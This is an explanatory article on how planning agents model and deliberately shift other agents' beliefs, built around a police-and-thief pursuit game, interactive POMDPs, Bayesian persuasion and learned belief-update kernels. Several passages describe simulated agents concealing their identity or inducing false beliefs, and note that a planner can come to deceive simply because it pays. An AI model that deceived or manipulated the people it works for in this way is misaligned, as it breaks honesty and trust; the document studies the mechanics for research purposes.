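# How planning agents learn to change other agents' beliefs for their own ends

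## What it means to change another agent's beliefs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. When several agents share a world, how well one does depends on how the others act, which depends on what they believe. An agent that plans ahead can therefore gain by changing those beliefs. For example, a pursuer that passes for a bystander gets closer to its target than one that charges. Computer scientists study how to build agents that plan this way, economists study how one party can influence another by choosing what information the other receives, and psychologists study how people change each other's beliefs for their own ends in everyday life.

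*Learning Theory of Mind for Multi-agent Planning* (Zhao, 2020), a UCLA master's thesis, describes a game in which a police agent, a thief and several randomly wandering passers-by move around a flat simulated world. The police agent must collide with the thief before time runs out, and the thief does not know which of the others is the police. This is a pursuit-evasion game, in which one side tries to catch or intercept the other. Many classic pursuit-evasion games are contests of speed and geometry. In the "homicidal chauffeur" problem, for example, a fast, clumsy car hunts a slow, nimble pedestrian, and each knows who the other is. Because Zhao's thief is unsure who the police agent is, the police agent can try to influence the thief's beliefs as well as close the distance.

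### Acting on what one cannot see

The state of a game is everything true of it at one moment: where each agent is, how fast it is moving, which one is the police. A hidden state is a part of the state that an agent cannot observe. The thief can see positions but not identities, so it keeps a belief about identities, which in this field means a probability for each possibility. Having a belief in this sense does not imply consciousness; the thief's belief about a stranger is a stored number between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has seen or what it believes. Zhao's thief runs from whichever agent it thinks is most likely to be the police. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The police earns 1 for a collision with the thief and loses 0.1 for every step without one.

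A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of one agent planning when it cannot see the full state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, list its six parts: the possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state after each action, the observations the agent may receive, the probability of each observation, and the rewards. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how things got there.)

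A game with two doors shows why changing a belief can be useful. Behind one door is a prize worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The player can also listen for a growl, which carries a penalty of 1 and points to the wrong door 15% of the time. With a single move left, opening a door beats listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. A player who starts with no idea is 85% sure after one growl, which is too little, and 97% sure after a second growl from the same side. Listening earns no reward itself, but it is useful because it changes the player's own belief before a choice with a large possible penalty. An agent that influences others applies the same logic to someone else's belief.

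A plain POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) instead includes models of those agents, with their beliefs, in the hidden state.

### Bayes' rule and the suspicious thief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief. Take each possibility, multiply its old probability (the prior) by how probable that possibility makes the new observation (the likelihood), then rescale so that the results add up to one. For a thief watching which way a stranger is heading, the new probability (the posterior) is

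$$P(\text{police} \mid \text{heading}) = \frac{P(\text{heading} \mid \text{police})\,P(\text{police})}{P(\text{heading} \mid \text{police})\,P(\text{police}) + P(\text{heading} \mid \text{passer-by})\,P(\text{passer-by})}$$

Zhao's thief starts by giving every stranger a probability of 0.5 of being the police. It then looks at the angle θ between the stranger's heading and the direction from the stranger to the thief. It expects police to head towards it, and it represents this with a von Mises distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle. To get numbers, set the parameter that controls how sharply the curve peaks to 1, and suppose that passers-by walk in every direction equally often. These choices are illustrative and do not come from the thesis. Relative to a passer-by, the likelihood that a police agent takes heading θ is then

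$$L(\theta) = \frac{\exp(\cos\theta)}{I_0(1)}$$

where I₀(1), about 1.266, is a constant that makes the police probabilities add up to one. Because the prior is 0.5, the new belief is simply L/(L + 1).

| Stranger's heading | cos θ | L | Thief's new belief that the stranger is police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the thief | 1 | 2.15 | 0.68 |
| Sideways | 0 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Directly away | −1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

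A sideways step slightly lowers the thief's belief that the stranger is police, because police would move sideways less often than someone wandering at random. A step about 76 degrees off the direct line to the thief leaves the belief unchanged. The effects build up because the belief after each step is the prior for the next. Two steps straight at the thief raise the belief to 0.82, while one step towards the thief and one step away lower it to 0.38.

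This calculation doesn't use the stranger's true identity. A police agent that walks sideways therefore gets the same 0.44 as a passer-by who does, which the police can exploit.

### Three ways to affect another agent

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that economists usually explain behaviour by preferences, technology and information, and that each offers a way to change it. One can change the payoff of an action, what is possible or easy, or what people know. In a version of the chase with streets and courts, the police could offer a lighter sentence for surrender, block an alley, or walk along like passers-by. Only the last of these leaves the thief's options and payoffs unchanged.

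Economists have separate theories for changing agents' payoffs and changing their beliefs. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) distinguishes mechanism design, which deals with incentives, from information design, or persuasion, which deals with the selective supply of information. In Kamenica's account, a mechanism designer chooses the game and takes as given who knows what, while an information designer chooses who knows what in a game that is already fixed.

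Edward Lazear's model of speed traps, which Kamenica recounts, shows how much information can do by itself. Suppose a 100-mile road has 20 patrols that each cover a mile, and a driver gains 1 from speeding over a mile but is fined 3 if caught. If the patrols choose their miles at random every day, a driver faces a 20% chance of a fine on each mile, an expected fine of 0.6, and speeds everywhere. If the patrols always sit on the same 20 miles, drivers slow down on those 20. But if drivers know only that the patrols are somewhere within a particular 50-mile stretch, the chance of a fine there is 40% and the expected fine is 1.2, so drivers obey the limit on all 50 miles, even though the fine and the number of patrols are the same and nobody has lied to them.

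Averaged over the 100 miles in the example, a driver's probability of meeting a patrol is 0.2 under all three schemes. Kamenica explains that if an observer understands how the evidence arises and applies Bayes' rule to it, the observer's possible posteriors must average out to its prior. Its beliefs can still differ greatly from case to case, but nobody can shift their average. Zhao's thief lacks this protection because its likelihood assumes that police head towards it. A police agent that has learned not to do so makes that assumption false without changing the thief's rule.

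Beliefs also differ from alleys in that one agent cannot directly change another's. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make this an explicit assumption of their framework, which rules out "mind control". An agent can affect another's beliefs only by changing the environment in a way the other agent observes. For example, the police move, the thief sees the movement and updates its belief according to its own rule, and its policy then uses that belief to choose a direction to run. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on defending against deceptive agents, analyses manipulation step by step, starting with the rate at which the observer's belief changes as the other agent's policy changes. If that rate is zero, as when the thief is looking the other way and misses a sideways walk, the later steps have no effect. A thief that has heard of plain-clothes police may see the same walk but read it as a bad sign.

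Changing an agent's belief may also fail to change its behaviour. Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, point out that getting someone to go to the post office requires her both to believe it is open and to want to post something, whereas removing either the belief or the desire is enough to keep her at home. They showed 80 adults animated stories and asked whether changing a character's action required changing both its belief and its desire or just one of them. Adults chose to change both 89% of the time when the aim was to start an action and 53% when it was to stop one. Children aged 8 to 10 showed the same pattern, but those aged 5 to 7 did not. By this reasoning, the police have the easier sort of task because they want to stop an action. The thief flees a stranger because it wants to stay free and believes the stranger is the police, so the police need only remove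 that belief.

### Predicting is not the same as influencing

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants, and to predict its behaviour from that. The usual test in children is the false-belief task, in which Sally leaves a marble in one place, someone moves it while she is out, and the child has to say where she will look for it. Children begin to pass between the ages of four and five. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) applies the idea to a neural network that predicts what simulated agents will do, and tests whether the network learns that agents can act on false beliefs. Zhao classifies the network as a model that perceives but does not plan.

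An agent can use predictions in its planning without trying to influence anyone. Suppose the police predicts that the thief will run north. If it goes north to cut the thief off, it is reacting, because it takes the thief's future behaviour as given and plans around it. To influence the thief, the police has to treat the thief's next belief as a consequence of its own move, for example by approaching at an angle so that the thief never decides to run. Zhao makes the same distinction and holds that most earlier multi-agent planners only reacted. Some newer systems also mainly react to predictions. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), an agent works out what its partner would choose, given the partner's estimated beliefs, and plans its own moves around that choice.

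Something that predicts an agent's behaviour well may be useless for changing it. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) illustrate this in *Planning with Theory of Mind*. Harold wants Lebanese food and thinks the food truck is in the north car park, but it has moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north just from knowing that he always goes where he last saw the truck. Now suppose she wants him to go south. She may have noticed that he uses the south door only on days when he is going to the south car park. That makes the door an excellent predictor, but urging him to use it would achieve nothing, because he would step outside and turn north. Getting him to look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck. To find that plan, Grace needs to know what causes Harold's beliefs, not just what tends to accompany his actions.

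Ho and colleagues also describe how people can influence others through habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes his smile, she may come to use the phrase more often without considering what is in his mind. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats whatever has earned it reward, can produce the same effect in a machine. Reliably changing what others believe therefore doesn't show that an agent represents their beliefs. The difference shows in new situations, because an agent with a causal model can still work out what to do when it has no relevant habits. Planning with a causal model takes more computation than habit, since the planner has to search through many possible actions for the few that bring about an otherwise unlikely outcome.

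Four everyday words with overlapping meanings describe all this, and later work formally defines some of them. Influence is affecting what someone thinks or does, by any means. Signalling is acting so that an observer will learn something, as when a teacher exaggerates a movement to show how it goes. Concealment is keeping an observer from learning something. Deception is deliberately getting an observer to believe something false. None of them requires speech. *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, describes how a person being watched can adjust her actions to shape the observer's beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes an agent that frames another for its own misdeed by leaving the misleading evidence within easy reach. In the thief's case, a police agent that keeps the belief at 0.5 is concealing its identity, while one that walks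 away to lower the belief to 0.23 is doing something closer to deception.

### What an influencing agent needs

An influencing agent chooses actions partly for their effect on the beliefs of another agent, the observer. Zhao's design gives the influencing agent four parts, and most methods in this field have some version of each.

A planning agent needs an estimate of what the observer believes now. The police agent cannot read the thief's 0.44 and has to infer it, so it holds a belief about a belief. The planning agent also needs a model of how the observer's belief will change after each action it might take, which Zhao calls the belief dynamics. In the worked example this model is the formula for L, but an agent that meets a stranger does not have the formula and must learn a substitute. The agent then needs a value for each belief the observer might hold, so that it can tell how bad being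 recognised would be. Finally, it needs a way to choose actions that weighs this harm against each action's other effects.

Suppose the police values certain recognition by the thief at −10 and complete anonymity at 0, with beliefs in between valued in proportion. If the thief's belief is 0.5, a step straight toward the thief raises it to 0.68, worth −6.8, while a step sideways lowers it to 0.44, worth −4.4. Approaching is therefore better only if being one step nearer is worth more than 2.4. It probably isn't when the police is far from the thief, but within arm's reach a step nearer is worth much more, and the police should stop pretending and move straight at the thief.

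## Planning with beliefs about beliefs, and what it costs

The police agent looked one step ahead when choosing between approaching and stepping sideways, and it used an invented penalty for recognition. In the interactive POMDP, which gives the general calculation, an agent looks several steps ahead, predicts how each of its actions will change the other agent's belief, and calculates the value of that change from what the other agent will then do.

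### The other agent as part of the hidden state

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the planning agent i and the other agent j. Agent i reasons about a hidden interactive state, which combines the physical state s with a model of j. In the chase, where the police agent is i and the thief is j, one interactive state might be that the police agent is ten metres north of the thief and the thief assigns a probability of 0.44 to that agent being the police.

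A full model of j consists of j's belief and its frame. The frame covers the actions open to j, what it can observe, how it thinks the world works, what it finds rewarding and how it weighs later rewards against earlier ones. Belief and frame together determine what j does, because the framework assumes that j picks the action it considers best, choosing with equal probability among any that tie. The framework also allows simpler models without beliefs, such as one in which j acts at random.

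Two assumptions keep the agents separate. Agent i cannot directly change j's model (the rule against "mind control" in the previous section), and it cannot directly observe it. The police can still interfere with the thief's senses, for instance by switching off a street light, because the light is part of the physical state.

### How an action reaches the other agent's belief

After each step, i revises the probability of every interactive state using an extended form of Bayes' rule:

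$$b_i'(s',b_j')=\beta\sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j)\sum_{a_j}\Pr(a_j\mid b_j)\,T_i(s'\mid s,a_i,a_j)\,O_i(o_i\mid s',a_i,a_j)\sum_{o_j}O_j(o_j\mid s',a_i,a_j)\,\tau(b_j'\mid b_j,a_j,o_j)$$

A prime marks a value after the step, b_j is j's belief, and a and o are an agent's action and observation. The equation leaves out j's frame, which does not change.

| Term | What it means in the chase |
|---|---|
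| b_i | How probable the police found this earlier combination of positions and thief's belief |
| Pr(a_j given b_j) | How probable it is that a thief with that belief makes this move |
| T_i | How probable it is that the two moves lead to the new positions |
| O_i | How probable those positions make what the police now sees |
| O_j | How probable they make each thing the thief might see |
| τ | 1 if the thief's own update would turn its old belief into the new one after seeing that, otherwise 0 |
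| β | Rescales the results so that they add up to one |

The term τ contains j's old belief, j's action and j's observation, but not i's action, so i's action can affect j's belief only through what j observes. T_i describes how i's action affects the physical state, and O_j gives the chance that j sees the result.

Suppose the police take the sideways step that lowers a watching thief's belief from 0.5 to 0.44, and are 80% sure that the thief was watching. Their second-level belief now gives an 80% probability that the thief's belief is 0.44 and a 20% probability that it is 0.5. If the thief then bolts, the term Pr(a_j given b_j) shifts weight towards whichever of these two beliefs makes bolting more likely.

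### What the other agent's belief is worth

The value of i's situation is the best total reward it can expect from there on:

$$U(b_i)=\max_{a_i}\Big\{\sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j)\,\bar R_i(s,b_j,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{o_i}\Pr(o_i\mid b_i,a_i)\,U(b_i')\Big\}$$

The first part is the expected reward for the current step, averaged over what j might do, and the second is the value of the situation that follows. The new belief b_i′ comes from the update above, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

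The equation does not require a reward for changing j's belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow rewards that depend on j's model, but they expect that usually only the physical state will matter. An I-POMDP agent can therefore come to deceive j simply because it calculates that j's false belief would help it achieve some other goal. In Zhao's game, being recognised lengthens the chase and so reduces the police's reward, and concealment is worthwhile if that loss is large enough.

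The equation also implies a minimum planning distance of two steps. The agents act at the same time, so i's action can affect j's belief only after j has made its current move, and the earliest payoff comes with j's next move. An agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to influence another agent's belief unless, as in the earlier example, someone has given it a value for that belief.

### Levels of belief

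If j's model contains a belief about i, and that belief contains a belief about j, the nesting can continue forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make it finite by starting from level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents. (This literature counts from zero, so a second-level belief belongs to a level-1 agent.) Planning for a level-1 police agent begins with solving the level-0 thief's problem, which predicts how the thief will act under each belief. Putting those predictions into the police agent's problem makes it a POMDP too. A level-2 thief considers that the police may be modelling a level-0 thief, so it has reason to distrust a sideways walk.

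Each agent can model others only up to the level below its own, and it may badly mispredict a deeper opponent. Later work gives the shallower agent a way to detect that it is being manipulated.

No program can carry out unlimited nesting exactly, although it would seem to remove this weakness. A program can get ever closer to the right belief update but never finish computing it. For example, if a thief computes which way the police will turn and goes the other way, while a police agent computes which way the thief will turn and follows, they cannot both be right. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, two limits on what formal systems and programs can settle about themselves.

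### A tiger game for two

The two-door game from the previous section also has a two-player version, played by Ida (agent i) and Jon (agent j). Growls still indicate the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time, but each player can now hear the other open a door. If Jon opens the right-hand door, Ida hears a creak from the right 90% of the time, and if he only listens, she hears silence 90% of the time. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Ida's payoffs depend only on her own choice and the tiger's position, so Jon matters to her only because he can make her information useless by opening a door.

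Ida starts with no idea where the tiger is and knows that Jon has none either. She works out that Jon will listen, since that is best for someone so unsure, and that his belief that the tiger is on the left will become 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the growl he hears. Before she hears anything herself, she gives a probability of 0.425 to "tiger left, Jon at 0.85" and 0.075 to "tiger left, Jon at 0.15", and the same probabilities to the mirror-image cases on the right. Then she hears a growl from the left and no creak. She multiplies the "left" cases by 0.85 and the "right" cases by 0.15, and rescales them to sum to 1. She is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that Jon's belief is 0.85. She has learned about Jon's belief without observing him do anything, because the same tiger produced both growls.

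The table extends the example by two rounds. For simplicity, it assumes that Jon always thinks Ida is listening and that he opens a door as soon as he is more than 90% sure.

| What Ida has just heard | Her belief that the tiger is on the left | Her belief about Jon's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | Certainly 0.5 |
| Growl left, silence | 0.85 | 0.85 (74.5%) or 0.15 (25.5%) |
| Growl left, silence | 0.97 | 0.97 (70%), 0.5 (25.5%) or 0.03 (4%) |
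| Growl left, creak right | 0.85 | 0.5 (97%), 0.85 or 0.15 (3% together) |

Before the last round, Ida thinks there is a 70% chance that Jon is sure enough to open the right-hand door. The creak almost confirms that he was. Jon knows that opening a door moves the tiger, so his belief must be back at 0.5. Ida's belief that the tiger is on the left falls from 0.97 to 0.85 even though she has heard a third growl from the left, because the first two growls were evidence of where the tiger was before the door opened. If she had heard the third growl without a creak, her belief would have risen to 0.98.

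Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi measured what such modelling gains over an ordinary POMDP that treats Jon as noise, with a 10% chance of opening each door. With one move left, the two methods do equally well. With two moves left, the I-POMDP does better because it accounts for how many moves Jon has left. In one such case, it estimates about a 3.4% chance that Jon will open a door, compared with 20% under the ordinary POMDP. With three or more moves left, it also gains from tracking his beliefs.

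In this example, Ida gains by predicting Jon, not by misleading him. This is typical of work with I-POMDPs, which has largely been about predicting other agents' actions and responding to them, as Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) observe in *What Do You Think I Think?*. The framework can represent influence, but computing a plan that uses it may take more computation than is practical.

### What an exact solution costs

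Planning takes fairly little computation when the agent can see the full state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a running time of order K⁴ operations when there are at most K states, K actions and K time steps. Hidden states make planning far harder. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning for a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, even when the state fully determines the observation. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. Similar hardness results cover approximate planning. With no limit on the number of steps, exact planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

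An I-POMDP has all these difficulties, and nesting multiplies them. If i considers M models of j, each of those models considers M models of i, and so on down l levels, then solving the I-POMDP requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels of nesting, that is about a thousand POMDPs. Considering only M models is already an approximation, since Jon's belief could be any number between 0 and 1.

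If later rewards count for less, an agent can approach the best plan in passes. Each pass looks one step further ahead and multiplies the error by at most the discount factor, γ. With rewards no larger than 100 and γ = 0.9, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's formula gives 66 passes to get within 1 of the true value. But the number of possible plans grows quickly with each pass, because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. In the one-player tiger game, with three actions and two possible growls, there are 3 plans for one move, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Solvers discard most of these plans, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

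*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) sorts the difficulties into three "curses". The curse of dimensionality is the size of the space of beliefs about beliefs. The curse of history is that the number of plans grows as the agent looks further ahead. The curse of nested reasoning is that each added level of nesting makes the other two worse.

### Approximations and what each gives up

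A particle filter replaces a complicated probability distribution with a sample of concrete guesses, called particles. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014, first published in 2009) extends the idea to nested beliefs. Each of i's particles is a physical state together with a model of j, whose belief may itself be a set of particles. To update, the filter solves j's model to get an action for j, moves the physical state forward, and splits the particle into one copy for each observation j might make. It weights each copy by the probabilities of j's observation and i's own, then draws a fresh sample according to the weights. In the tiger game with two particles, this gives four weighted copies and the correct 0.85.

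As the number of particles increases, the result approaches the exact update. But the filter samples the same number at every level, so 100 particles become 10,000 with two levels of nesting. In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's tests, level-2 beliefs needed considerably more particles than level-1 beliefs for similar accuracy. The filter doesn't reduce the curse of history. For that, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz plan only for a sample of likely observations, which reduces accuracy when an unlikely observation would have mattered.

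Another approach is to plan only for beliefs that can arise. Perez Barrenechea (2007) developed a method for I-POMDPs that keeps only the plans that are best at a chosen set of beliefs. Hoang and Low tested a method of this kind, interactive point-based value iteration, which starts from a short list of j's possible initial beliefs and follows them forward. If j's true initial belief is not on the list, the predictions can go wrong from the first move. The number of reachable beliefs also grows very quickly as the agent plans further ahead. In a game with 10 physical states, 3 actions and 8 observations, looking two steps ahead involved 66,110 interactive states. Looking three steps ahead involved 1,587,010, and the program ran out of memory after ten hours.

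Hoang and Low's own proposal, I-POMDP Lite, goes further and simplifies j's reasoning. It assumes that j sees the whole physical state and believes that i does too. At the bottom level, j expects i to act at random and plans accordingly. At higher levels, each agent plans against a mixture of the levels below. This gives a fixed table of what j will probably do in each physical state, which i uses to solve a single POMDP. The computation needed to predict j grows only linearly with the number of levels and the number of steps planned ahead. When the predictions are wrong, i's loss is at most proportional to the size of the error.

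I-POMDP Lite worked well in the zero-sum games it was tested on, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It took 0.45 seconds to plan three steps ahead, while the point-based method took 177 seconds to plan two. I-POMDP Lite averaged 17.4 points against an opponent that saw only part of the state, compared with 13.3 for the point-based player. Against an opponent that saw the whole state, I-POMDP Lite averaged 24.2 points, while the point-based player, which had assumed an opponent that saw only part of the state, lost an average of 37.9.

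I-POMDP Lite leaves out what an agent needs to plan to influence beliefs, though, because it assumes that j sees the whole state and so has no uncertainty to exploit. Police who modelled a thief this way would assume the thief always knew which stranger was the police, so they would see no point in walking sideways. Hoang and Low show that their substitute is accurate when both agents sense the world well, which is also when hiding anything is hardest. Their results show that an agent can often compete well without modelling its opponent's beliefs, but not how well it could change them.

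### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) notes that the particle-filter and tree-search methods for I-POMDPs had been tested only on simple games with discrete states, and that the space of beliefs grows exponentially with each added order of belief.

Some researchers have made the belief update itself faster. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) trains neural networks to propose good samples at each level. In two test domains, this greatly reduced computation while keeping accuracy similar. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language for modeling agents that reason about one another. Models written in memo need much less code and run far faster on modern hardware. Neither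 method reduces the number of possible plans.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, keep the levels of reasoning but let every agent see the physical state, so each agent is uncertain only about how deeply the others reason. Their agent also plans as though that uncertainty will vanish after its next move. The calculation is then always possible, but the agent has no reason to probe an opponent to learn more about it. The researchers leave experiments to later work.

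Callaghan and colleagues update the beliefs but do not solve the I-POMDP. A person teaches a software learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner estimates what the teacher thinks it knows and speaks up when the teacher seems mistaken, for example by pointing out that the rule might still be about the cards' fill and not their shape. In tests with 30 people, these remarks led teachers to choose significantly more informative cards. The learner changes the teacher's beliefs by modelling them, but it uses a formula to choose each remark for the current moment and does not plan a sequence.

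The method closest to a scalable solver replaces explicit planning with training. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. They write some fixed level-0 strategies by hand and train level-1 partners to adapt to them. They then freeze those partners and train a level-2 agent against them, without telling it which partner it has. Because each level trains against finished policies from the level below, the agent doesn't have to solve its partner's problem again at every step. It succeeded more often than earlier methods with unfamiliar adaptive partners and with 25 human players. The method stops at level 2 and assumes that partners adapt by this kind of reasoning. The agent uses a learned summary of the play so far instead of a probability distribution over its partner's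 beliefs. As with any trained policy, a good score doesn't show that the agent represents what its partner believes.

Most of the planners above also assume that the planning agent already knows a lot about the other agent. In the tiger game, Ida knows Jon's payoffs, how well he hears, and how he updates his belief, but not the belief itself. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz make the same assumption when they test their filter on that game, and I-POMDP Lite needs to know what the opponent wants in order to predict what it will do. Solvers for ordinary POMDPs need similar knowledge of the physical world. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists four standard solvers, all of which need either the probabilities that govern the environment or a simulator of it. A police agent that has just met a thief has neither the probabilities nor a simulator for the thief's suspicions.

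## Learning how another agent's beliefs change

In Zhao's thesis, the police agent learns how the thief's suspicions change by playing against the thief many times. It learns using neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the networks' outputs match a set of examples. The thesis grew out of a 2019 draft paper by Zhao, Siyuan Qi, Ying Nian Wu and Song-Chun Zhu, a project that Qi led.

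### Predicting, then correcting

The police agent keeps a second-level belief, which here gives a probability to each belief the thief might hold. After every move it first predicts how the thief's belief has changed, then corrects the prediction using what it observes. If B is the second-level belief and b is the thief's belief, the two steps are

$$\hat B_t(b')=\int p(b'\mid b,\,o_{t-1},\,a_{t-1})\,B_{t-1}(b)\,db$$

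$$B_t(b')=\alpha\;p(o_t\mid b')\,\hat B_t(b')$$

A prime marks the thief's belief after the move, and a hat marks the second-level belief before correction. The police agent's own observation and action are o and a, and α rescales the result so that it sums to one. The integral sums over every belief the thief might have held. Its first factor is the belief dynamics, the probability of each new belief given the old one.

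Computing the belief dynamics exactly requires the nested calculation that makes I-POMDPs so computationally demanding, as well as a model of the thief's senses and reasoning. Zhao replaces this calculation with a learned matrix. The correction step also needs the probability of each observation under each belief the thief might hold, which the police agent doesn't know. A second network therefore estimates the thief's belief directly.

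### A matrix in place of the thief's reasoning

The thief's belief about one stranger is a pair of numbers, the probability that the stranger is police and the probability that it is a passer-by. A transition kernel, written κ, is a matrix that turns the old pair into a new one. For example (the numbers are illustrative):

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.88&0\\0.12&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.44\\0.56\end{pmatrix}$$

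This kernel moves 12% of the probability on "police" to "passer-by". It lowers the thief's belief in "police" from 0.5 to 0.44, as a sideways step did in the earlier example. Each column of a kernel adds up to one, so the result is always a valid set of probabilities.

A neural network generates the kernel, so the matrix can differ for every situation and every action the police agent considers. The network's inputs are the positions of the police agent and the thief, the distance between them, and one of the four directions in which the police agent can accelerate. The network has three layers and ends with a softmax over each column of the matrix, which makes the column's entries positive and sum to one. After training, the network should produce a matrix that moves probability towards "police" when the police agent approaches the thief, and away from it when the police agent retreats.

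Multiplying the belief by the kernel saves computation because, with n possibilities, a prediction takes about n² multiplications, however elaborate the thief's reasoning is. The kernel can depend on positions and actions in complicated ways, but once the network has produced it, its effect on the belief is linear, so a graph of new belief against old is a straight line.

### Combining the prediction with an estimate

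The estimation network is smaller and guesses the thief's present belief from the current observation alone. The police agent also has a guess from the kernel, and Zhao combines the two as a Kalman filter does. A Kalman filter that tracks an aircraft, for example, predicts the aircraft's position, then averages the prediction with a noisy radar reading, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.

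Zhao represents the second-level belief as a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean is the police agent's best guess at the thief's belief, and the covariance measures how uncertain that guess is. The prediction step gives

$$\mu_p=\kappa\,\mu_{t-1},\qquad \Sigma_p=\Sigma_D+\kappa\,\Sigma_{t-1}\,\kappa^{\top}$$

and the correction step gives

$$\Sigma_t=\left(\Sigma_p^{-1}+\Sigma_o^{-1}\right)^{-1},\qquad \mu_t=\Sigma_t\left(\Sigma_p^{-1}\mu_p+\Sigma_o^{-1}\mu_o\right)$$

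Here Σ_D is extra uncertainty that allows for an imperfect kernel, μ_o is the estimation network's guess, and Σ_o describes how far such guesses usually fall from the truth. The transpose κ^⊤ is κ with its rows and columns swapped. Zhao's equation leaves out the transpose. This looks like a mistake, because the formula does not always give a valid covariance without it.

With only two possibilities, one number is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose the police agent's guess at the thief's belief is 0.5, with a typical error of 0.1. The police agent steps sideways, and the kernel above lowers the guess to 0.44. If the kernel itself adds a typical error of 0.05, the prediction's error stays at about 0.1. The estimation network then outputs 0.6, with a typical error of 0.2. Because the prediction's error is half the network's, the prediction gets about four times the weight, and the combined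 guess is 0.47 with an error of 0.09.

The linear kernel makes this short calculation possible, because a bell curve that passes through a linear step is still a bell curve. A particle filter would need hundreds of samples for the same job. But the police agent can't represent some kinds of uncertainty with a single bell curve. For example, the thief's belief may be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether it saw a suspicious move, and a curve centred on 0.5 puts the most weight on a belief the thief doesn't hold. The curve can also extend below 0 or above 1, so Zhao rescales beliefs after adding the noise.

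### Whether the kernel can be exact

Zhao argues that a suitable kernel always exists, so the approximation can in theory be exact. The proof is sound, but the result is weaker than it first appears. For a particular history of observations and actions, Zhao takes an agent's belief just before and just after an action and builds a kernel that turns the first into the second. The kernel may differ for every history, but the network receives only the latest observation and action. It is also easy to find a matrix for a single pair of beliefs, because a matrix whose columns are all copies of the new belief turns any old belief into it.

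The proof covers only the prediction step of an agent's update, before new evidence arrives. The kernel in the proof would leave the belief of Zhao's thief unchanged, because no stranger's identity changes during the game. The thief learns only by applying Bayes' rule to what it sees, and the learned kernel has to imitate this.

Under Bayes' rule, an agent's updated belief is not a linear function of its prior belief. A simple example, which is not in the thesis, shows how much this matters. Suppose the thief sees a movement that is three times as probable from police as from a passer-by.

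| Thief's belief before | After Bayes' rule | Straight line through the outer two | Closest valid kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A straight line that matches Bayes' rule for beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.61 for a belief of 0.5, where Bayes' rule gives 0.75. A kernel can't produce this line, because it would turn a belief of 1 into 1.05. The last column shows the kernel with the smallest worst-case error over the three beliefs, which is off by 0.11 for two of them.

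The mismatch arises because the share of probability that Bayes' rule moves depends on how convinced the thief already is. After a sideways step, Bayes' rule moves 19% of the "police" probability when the thief's belief is 0.1, 12% when it is 0.5 and only 3% when it is 0.9. The kernel in the example always moves 12%. If the police agent applied this kernel to a thief with a belief of 0.9, it would expect five sideways steps to lower the belief to 0.47, but Bayes' rule would lower it only to 0.73. The police agent would think it had become anonymous again while the thief was still ready to run.

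The kernel network can partly compensate because its output depends on position. If a thief at a certain distance is usually suspicious, training fits the matrix for that distance to suspicious thieves. The kernel can then be accurate on routes the police agent often takes but wrong when the agent reaches the same spot by an unusual route.

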